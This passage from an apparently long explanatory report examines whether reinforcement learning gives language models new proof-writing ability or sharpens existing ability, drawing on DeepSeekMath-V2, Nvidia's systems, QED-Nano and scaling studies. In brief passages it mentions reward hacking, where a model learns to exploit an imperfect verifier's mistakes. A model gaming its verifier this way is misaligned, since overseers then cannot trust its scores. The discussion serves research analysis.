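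The competition panel, which accepted a proof only if all 16 votes were in favor, worked because the two specialists made different mistakes. The fine-tuned version accepted eight wrong proofs, six of which the other specialist rejected. Requiring only 14 votes would have accepted about as many additional wrong proofs as correct ones. These rates would differ on ordinary drafts, because the team had filled the sample with difficult proofs that scored well, including every proof the panel had accepted.

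The audit makes it less likely that better proof-writing alone explains the gains in Nvidia's search. It also found that a third of the proofs that passed the general release's eight checks were wrong, which weakens the claim that a search with an untrained checker would have done equally well.

### Gold by imitation

In Nvidia's development tests, specialist models trained by imitation scored similarly to those trained by reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters that reached gold level, scoring 35 points on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Nvidia fine-tuned it on 816,000 examples of writing and checking proofs, all generated by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The reinforcement learning that followed covered instructions, science questions, tool use, human preferences, long documents and programming, but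 the paper lists no stage of it on proofs.

Some of these later stages shortened the model's reasoning and could make its mathematics worse. Yang and colleagues therefore included a stage that trained the model to match earlier versions of itself in areas where it had got worse. For mathematics, it was trained to match the fine-tuned model from before any reinforcement learning. The model's skill at proofs thus seems to have come mostly from imitation, though the human-preference stage, which included some mathematical responses, may have contributed a little.

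The rest of the improvement came from search, which raised the score on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench from 40.7 percent after the first round to 53.4 percent after the fifth. Li and colleagues measured the same model at 28.6 percent without search, using a different grader. The Olympiad score of 35 is less reliable than Nvidia's official 2026 result because the proofs were graded by one former gold medallist who co-wrote the report, except for the long calculation on Problem 2, which a language model checked.

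This result matters for the 2025 gold medals because it shows that a developer with enough good proofs to imitate and a search program can reach 35 points, a gold score, without reinforcement learning on proofs. Google DeepMind had a curated corpus of high-quality solutions, and OpenAI had trained on high-quality mathematical data, so either could have gained something this way.

But the student was distilled from Speciale, which, according to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek had trained with proof rewards like those of DeepSeekMath-V2. The student's scores therefore fit both the new-ability view and the sharpening view. Reinforcement learning may have created the skill in Speciale, which the student then learned by imitation, or Speciale's base model may already have had it.

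*QED-Nano* reports scores at each stage for a small model that did not reach gold level, averaged over three attempts at each proof. On IMO-ProofBench, the model's score rose from 20.4 percent to 39.5 after imitating DeepSeekMath-V2, 40.0 after reinforcement learning and 56.9 with search. On ProofBench, a separate set of problems, the scores were 19.5, 33.3, 44.9 and 62.6. Reinforcement learning added 0.5 points on the first test and 11.6 on the second. Imitation produced most of the improvement before search on the first test and just over half on the second.

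This division is complicated by two details of the training. After imitation, the model often produced rambling answers hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and early in reinforcement learning about 60 percent of its attempts ran past the length limit. Learning to finish within the limit would have raised its score even if its mathematics had not improved. The developers also compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a version that trained the model to summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The two versions scored about the same in a single turn, but the one trained with summaries gained more when it could use them over several turns. Part of the gain from search can therefore come from training the model to use it.

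Their human evaluator noticed circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications in the starting model's proofs, and linked these faults to heavy training on final answers. If that is right, imitation may have doubled the score partly by removing these faults. Such a gain could come quickly from a few thousand examples, as it did here, and would support the view that the starting model already had much of the mathematical ability.

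### DeepSeekMath-V2, the source of many of the proofs

These systems are not independent. SU-01 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 were trained to imitate Speciale, QED-Nano to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2, and Nvidia's 2026 specialist to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Pro. SU-01's proof reward also came from DeepSeekMath-V2. DeepSeek's models supplied much of the skill that the other groups measured, so DeepSeek's own results carry special weight as evidence.

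Shao and colleagues built DeepSeekMath-V2 without using proofs from a stronger outside model. With search, the model solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems, and mathematical experts assessed the proofs. It also scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition where the best human score was 90. Yang and colleagues list its expert-graded scores on IMO-ProofBench as 99.0 percent on the basic half and 61.9 percent on the advanced half, the latter close to the 65.7 percent scored by Google DeepMind's gold-medal system.

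This is the strongest open evidence that a developer can reach gold level through a proof reward and search without copying a better prover. It supports the idea that reinforcement learning contributed much to the 2025 medals, since DeepSeek followed a similar path to the same score, but it does not measure how much. Shao and colleagues began with a model already fine-tuned on reasoning in mathematics and programming. In each cycle, they trained the verifier first and used its weights as the starting point for the proof writer, so the proof writer's score also reflects any skill it gained from learning to check proofs.

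DeepSeekMath-V2 searched very extensively. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. In each later round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight critiques, and wrote one revision per pair, for 512 new proofs. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. If every revision received 64 checks, each round of revision took 32,768 checks, and 16 rounds would have taken more than half a million. *QED-Nano* reports a score of 57.9 percent for DeepSeekMath-V2 on the whole of IMO-ProofBench, averaged over three attempts and apparently without this search. With search, the experts' grades came to 80.2 percent. Different graders scored the two results, but the gap suggests that search helped considerably here too.

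Shao and colleagues tested smaller amounts of search on 31 problems from the 2024 Olympiad's shortlist. The average proof improved as the model revised its work up to seven times, and the proofs it rated highest were much better than its average. Without any revision, the model also scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems. However, their own verifier graded both tests, and it had also supplied the training reward. A model that had learned to exploit the verifier's weaknesses would have done well in these tests too, so the experts' grades are much better evidence.

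### No graded proofs from a base model

None of these groups reports graded proofs from a true base model over a large number of attempts. The first model in SU-01's table already had extensive training on physics and mathematics, Nvidia's comparison starts with a finished general release, and QED-Nano began as a reasoning model. Shao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues name the base models their systems were built on but give no proof scores for them. There is little commercial reason to collect such scores. Li and colleagues found it more efficient to fine-tune a model that had already been post-trained than to teach a base model the same way of reasoning.

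The effects of search are therefore better established than those of reinforcement learning. Researchers can test the same weights with and without search, and the difference in scores is what search added for that model. A rise in single-attempt scores after reinforcement learning, however, could mean either that the model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve (sharpening) or that it learned to solve new ones (expansion).

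The QED-Nano team came closest to collecting the necessary data. They ran their starting model 128 times on each of about 5,000 training problems and had GPT-OSS-20B grade every proof. They discarded the problems on which no attempt succeeded, and those problems would make a good test. If the trained model solved many of them within 128 attempts, and people confirmed the proofs, that would be direct evidence that training had expanded the model's abilities beyond those of the starting model.

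Failures in such a test would also be fairly convincing. If the grader wrongly accepted only 1 percent of bad proofs, a problem the model never solved would still have a 72 percent chance of at least one apparent success in 128 attempts. A problem with no apparent successes was therefore probably very hard for the starting model, unless the grader also rejected sound proofs. To settle the dispute about base models, someone would have to repeat the test on a base model, with example proofs in the prompt to show it what to write.

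## Whether findings on small models hold for frontier models

If someone repeated that test on a base model, the model would probably be small, and the result might not apply to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models. The same doubt applies to the published evidence for sharpening. In April 2025, researchers concluded from small models that reinforcement learning does not give a model abilities that its base model lacks. Three months later, two much more capable models wrote proofs that earlier models could not. Someone could argue that the gold medals refuted those studies, or at least that the companies' training was so different that the studies no longer apply.

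The gold-medal results do not refute the studies of small models, because those studies never implied that trained models would score badly. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, and with every one, the share of held-out problems that the trained model solved in one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the share that the base model solved within 256 attempts. Closing this gap would more than double the trained model's single-attempt score, even if it solved no problem that the base model could not. A large jump in scores is therefore compatible with sharpening.

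The weaker claim, that frontier training is too different for findings on small models to hold, is more plausible. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) notes that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. The table lists the main differences.

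| | Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments | Gold-medal models of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 to 32 billion parameters | Unpublished |
| Amount of reinforcement learning | Up to 450 steps, or about 460,000 attempts, in their own runs | Unpublished |
| Reasoning length | 8,192 tokens in their own training runs, 16,384 in tests | Hours of reasoning; token counts unpublished |
| Training problems | 2,000 competition problems in their own runs | Unpublished |
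| Reward | Correct final answer | Beyond automatic checks at OpenAI; details unpublished at both companies |
| Starting model | Base model | Unpublished |

### Larger models

The closest published test of sharpening on a frontier model uses Magistral Medium, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral. In their slides for the December 2025 NeurIPS conference, Yue and colleagues describe its reasoning as near-frontier. They report that their conclusion "currently holds" for it, meaning that with enough attempts, the trained model does not surpass the one it started from. Mistral trained Magistral Medium by reinforcement learning alone, without examples from another reasoning model, so distillation does not affect the comparison.

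This is useful evidence that the crossover is not limited to small models. But it comes from one model trained with answer rewards, and Yue and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. The starting model, Mistral Medium 3, was also a commercial release, so it had presumably had some post-training.

Other experiments show that a model's size can determine whether reinforcement learning works at all. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models a network of ten yes-or-no variables and the probabilities linking them, then asked for the probability of an outcome. They trained models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, either by reinforcement learning or by supervised fine-tuning on the correct probabilities. The questions were of three types: what an observation implies, what would follow from an intervention, and what would have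 happened if something had been different.

On questions of the type used in training, reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning only for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, and only on observations and interventions. On what-if questions it did worse at every size. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model tried to work through the probabilities step by step but rarely succeeded. After training, it just stated an answer. The larger models kept reasoning and made fewer errors. Lu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a model with enough initial competence, so a failure on a very small model is weak evidence about a large one. However, they measured single answers and compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, so the larger models' gains could be sharpening.

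A stronger base model can support both sides of the dispute. In the 40-step proof example again, if the base model gets each step right 80 percent of the time, only about one group of 16 attempts in 470 contains a complete proof, so training seldom has anything to reinforce. If a larger base model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes the proof once in 68 attempts (0.9^40 ≈ 0.015). About one group in five then contains a success, which gives reinforcement learning far more successes to reinforce. But the larger model would also solve the problem 98 percent of the time if it had 256 attempts, so there is less for training to add.

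A frontier developer can train on problems that give a small model no reward. *Magistral Summary*, by samot-gc, describes how Mistral chose its training problems. The company first filtered them with an older model, Mistral Large 2, and trained a stronger model on those that remained. It then used the stronger model to reassess the whole collection. Mistral's researchers considered this second pass crucial because, with the older model alone, they would have discarded hard problems as unsolvable.

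### More reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest published study of what happens as reinforcement learning continues, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 of those hours, with mathematics problems and answer rewards. The run lasted 7,400 steps, about 3.5 times as many as ProRL. They found that the average success rate on held-out problems, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

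R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the training compute, R₀ the starting success rate and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1, a run with ten times the midpoint compute gets 91 percent of the possible gain, and a run with a hundred times gets 99 percent. A tenfold increase in compute can thus matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where it starts. Fitted to the first half of the long run, the curve predicted the second half closely.

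Several results suggest that frontier training could exceed the limits found in academic studies. The performance ceiling depended on the training recipe, and some methods that looked better at small compute budgets were worse at large ones. Fixing the numerical precision of the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A fault in a small study's training method can therefore look like a limit of reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found little difference between six algorithms, but they compared short runs, which may not have shown which algorithm would do best with much more compute.

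A larger model also had a higher performance ceiling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, reports that Llama 4 Scout, a model with 16 expert subnetworks, passed the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Allowing longer answers and using larger training batches also raised the ceiling, though progress was slower at first.

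But these curves track the average success rate, which cannot separate sharpening from expansion. An average of 0.61 could come from a model that always solves 61 percent of the problems and never solves the rest, or from one that solves each problem 61 percent of the time. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model would still solve 61 percent of the problems, while the second would solve nearly all of them. Determining whether the long run expanded what the model could solve would require comparing pass@k at large k for the starting and finished models.

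The small-model evidence on pass@k is mixed. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32, the trained model's pass@128 rose slightly, but the base model still overtook it. They stopped that run after 220 steps because they lacked computing resources, and left open whether much more training could reverse the result. *MATH-Beyond* (2026) collects high-school-style problems that common open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve even with many attempts. ProRL's trained model did poorly on them with 1,024 attempts each. Long training did not let that model solve many problems that similar models can't, but it had only 1.5 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about a frontier model.

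### More problems, longer reasoning and other rewards

Repeating a small set of problems may explain some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw, but not all of it. Their longest run went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) went through 48,000 mathematics problems only about twice, generating some 1.6 million attempts. They trained the base model Qwen3-14B-Base and the instruction-tuned model Gemma-3-12B-IT. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was again a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1,024.

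The result was different on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen's pass@1 on BoxNet rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1,024 from 34.0 to 51.0 percent. Gemma's pass@1,024 also rose, even though its pass@1 fell. The choice of training problems also affected the results. On a set of programming problems, training Qwen on mathematics and adding 5,000 programming problems to that training had opposite effects on its pass@1,024.

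Cheng and colleagues explain both expansion and narrowing by a change in how often the model chooses each strategy. In their theory, training on one set of problems makes the strategies that work there more likely on other problems too. Suppose only one strategy solves a certain problem, and the model chooses it with a probability of 0.001 and always carries it out correctly. The model then has a 64 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the probability of that strategy to 0.01, the chance rises to almost 100 percent. If training favours other strategies and lowers it to 0.0001, the chance falls to 10 percent. Both expansion and narrowing can happen without the model learning any new strategy.

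To look for such changes, they sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after training, and used a language model to group the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. This is weak evidence that training produced new strategies, because a second batch from the base model would also contain some strategies missing from the first. A strategy the base model uses a tenth of the time has a 19 percent chance of being absent from 16 samples.

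Longer reasoning has not removed the crossover so far. Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens in most of their tests, and Yue and colleagues found similar results with about the same limit for DeepCoder-14B, a programming model. These limits are short for Olympiad proofs, since even the 30-billion-parameter SU-01 wrote first drafts with a median length of 106,000 tokens. A higher limit would probably help trained models more than base models. The two correct base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print for hard AIME problems are about 1,000 tokens long, so the limit hardly constrained the base model.

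Comparisons based on the number of attempts are complicated by differences in attempt length. One 100,000-token attempt by a trained model uses as many tokens as a hundred 1,000-token attempts by its base model. If the trained model can use its longer attempt to find and repair errors, it may solve problems that a hundred short attempts would miss. Whether that counts as an expansion of the base model's abilities depends on whether the comparison gives both models the same number of attempts or the same number of tokens. Either way, studies that use short answers cannot show how much a model gains from learning to reason for hours.

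One of those two printed solutions also shows why the type of reward matters. The problem gives the number of residents of a town who own each of four things, and the four numbers add up to 2,024. The base model mistakenly gets 1,924, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. A reward based only on the final answer would give this solution full marks, but an Olympiad coordinator would not. Base models' lead at large k may therefore be smaller when proofs are graded than when only answers are checked.

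However, a larger training run does not automatically improve a proof reward. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit when it depends less on independent evidence. More training with an imperfect verifier gives the model more chances to learn the verifier's mistakes. They also argue that a good reward has limited value if the model keeps training on familiar problems. A frontier developer would therefore need a better verifier and a wider range of problems as well as more compute.

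### Better pretraining as a rival explanation

Google DeepMind and OpenAI may also have started from better base models than the ones used to train the spring 2025 models. A better base model could write better proofs after the same reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the jump came from better reinforcement learning.

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gave the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on text they had not seen. Log-perplexity is the logarithm of the measure of surprise described earlier, and lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that log-perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out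 almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

Most of the later improvement came after the Olympiad. In a footnote to his essay, which is described in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki says that the curve steepened sharply in 2026. Mowshowitz likewise sees pretraining improving again only from GPT-5.3 onward. If OpenAI's base models were improving slowly in mid-2025, that is evidence that its sudden gain in proof-writing came from new post-training or search rather than better pretraining.

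OpenAI has never said which base model it used for the Olympiad, so the question can't be answered from these figures. Mowshowitz treats GPT-4.5, a larger model, as an exception to the flat trend. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, five months before the contest, so it had a stronger base model available by then. The Olympiad model may have started from GPT-4.5, from an older model or from one that OpenAI never released.

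The measure also has little to do with proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured how well its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Mid-training on mathematics could greatly improve a model's proofs and barely change that score. Even small changes in the score can matter. If the log-perplexity of a 1,000-token text falls by 0.01, the model becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times more likely to write that exact text. Much of such a gain may concern wording rather than correctness, but the rate at which a model writes sound proofs can still change while the curve stays almost flat.

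Mowshowitz mentions that a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may have affected the curve, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects its shape is an artefact of measurement. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki also acknowledges that the measure misses the large gains from step-by-step reasoning. Google DeepMind has published no comparable figures, so we can't infer anything from the curve about the base model behind its gold medal.

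Pachocki, who knows OpenAI's training methods, writes in his essay that pretraining creates a model's capabilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are ways to "elicit the latent capabilities of that model". This is close to the sharpening view. But Pachocki calls the picture simplified and was arguing for a measure of pretraining. He also does not say how often a base model could write an Olympiad proof before further training.

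### Which findings should carry over

The findings most likely to hold for frontier models follow from how the training works. When every attempt in a GRPO group earns the same reward, the advantages are zero whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 1 trillion. Rewarding correct final answers reinforces lucky guesses in models of any size. Training on a stronger model's solutions brings in information that the trained model's own attempts may not contain. He and colleagues found that GRPO favours proofs the model is already likely to produce. This tendency should also appear in larger models trained in the same way, but a company that used a different algorithm could have avoided it.

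Other findings depend on a particular model and training budget. These include the number of attempts at which a base model catches up, the share of hard problems that training fails to teach, and how far pass@256 falls after 450 steps. These numbers are unlikely to be the same for a larger model trained on more varied problems. Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that even an apparent ceiling can move when developers change the training recipe.

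It is harder to say whether the narrowing would occur in frontier models. It has appeared in models of many sizes, including Magistral Medium, so it is not just a side effect of very small experiments. It happens partly because trained models give less varied answers. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, it did slightly better at large k but still trailed the base model. Sampling more randomly from a trained frontier model might therefore not recover everything its base model could solve.

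Whether training narrows or expands the range also depends on how rarely the base model succeeded. Qwen's range clearly expanded on BoxNet, where the base model seldom succeeded. Losses were most common in short-answer mathematics, where the base model already solved many problems given enough attempts. Complete Olympiad proofs were probably rare for the base models of 2025, as successes on BoxNet were for Qwen. Training therefore had more room to expand the range than the usual mathematics tests suggest, provided that it produced some partial or complete successes to reinforce.
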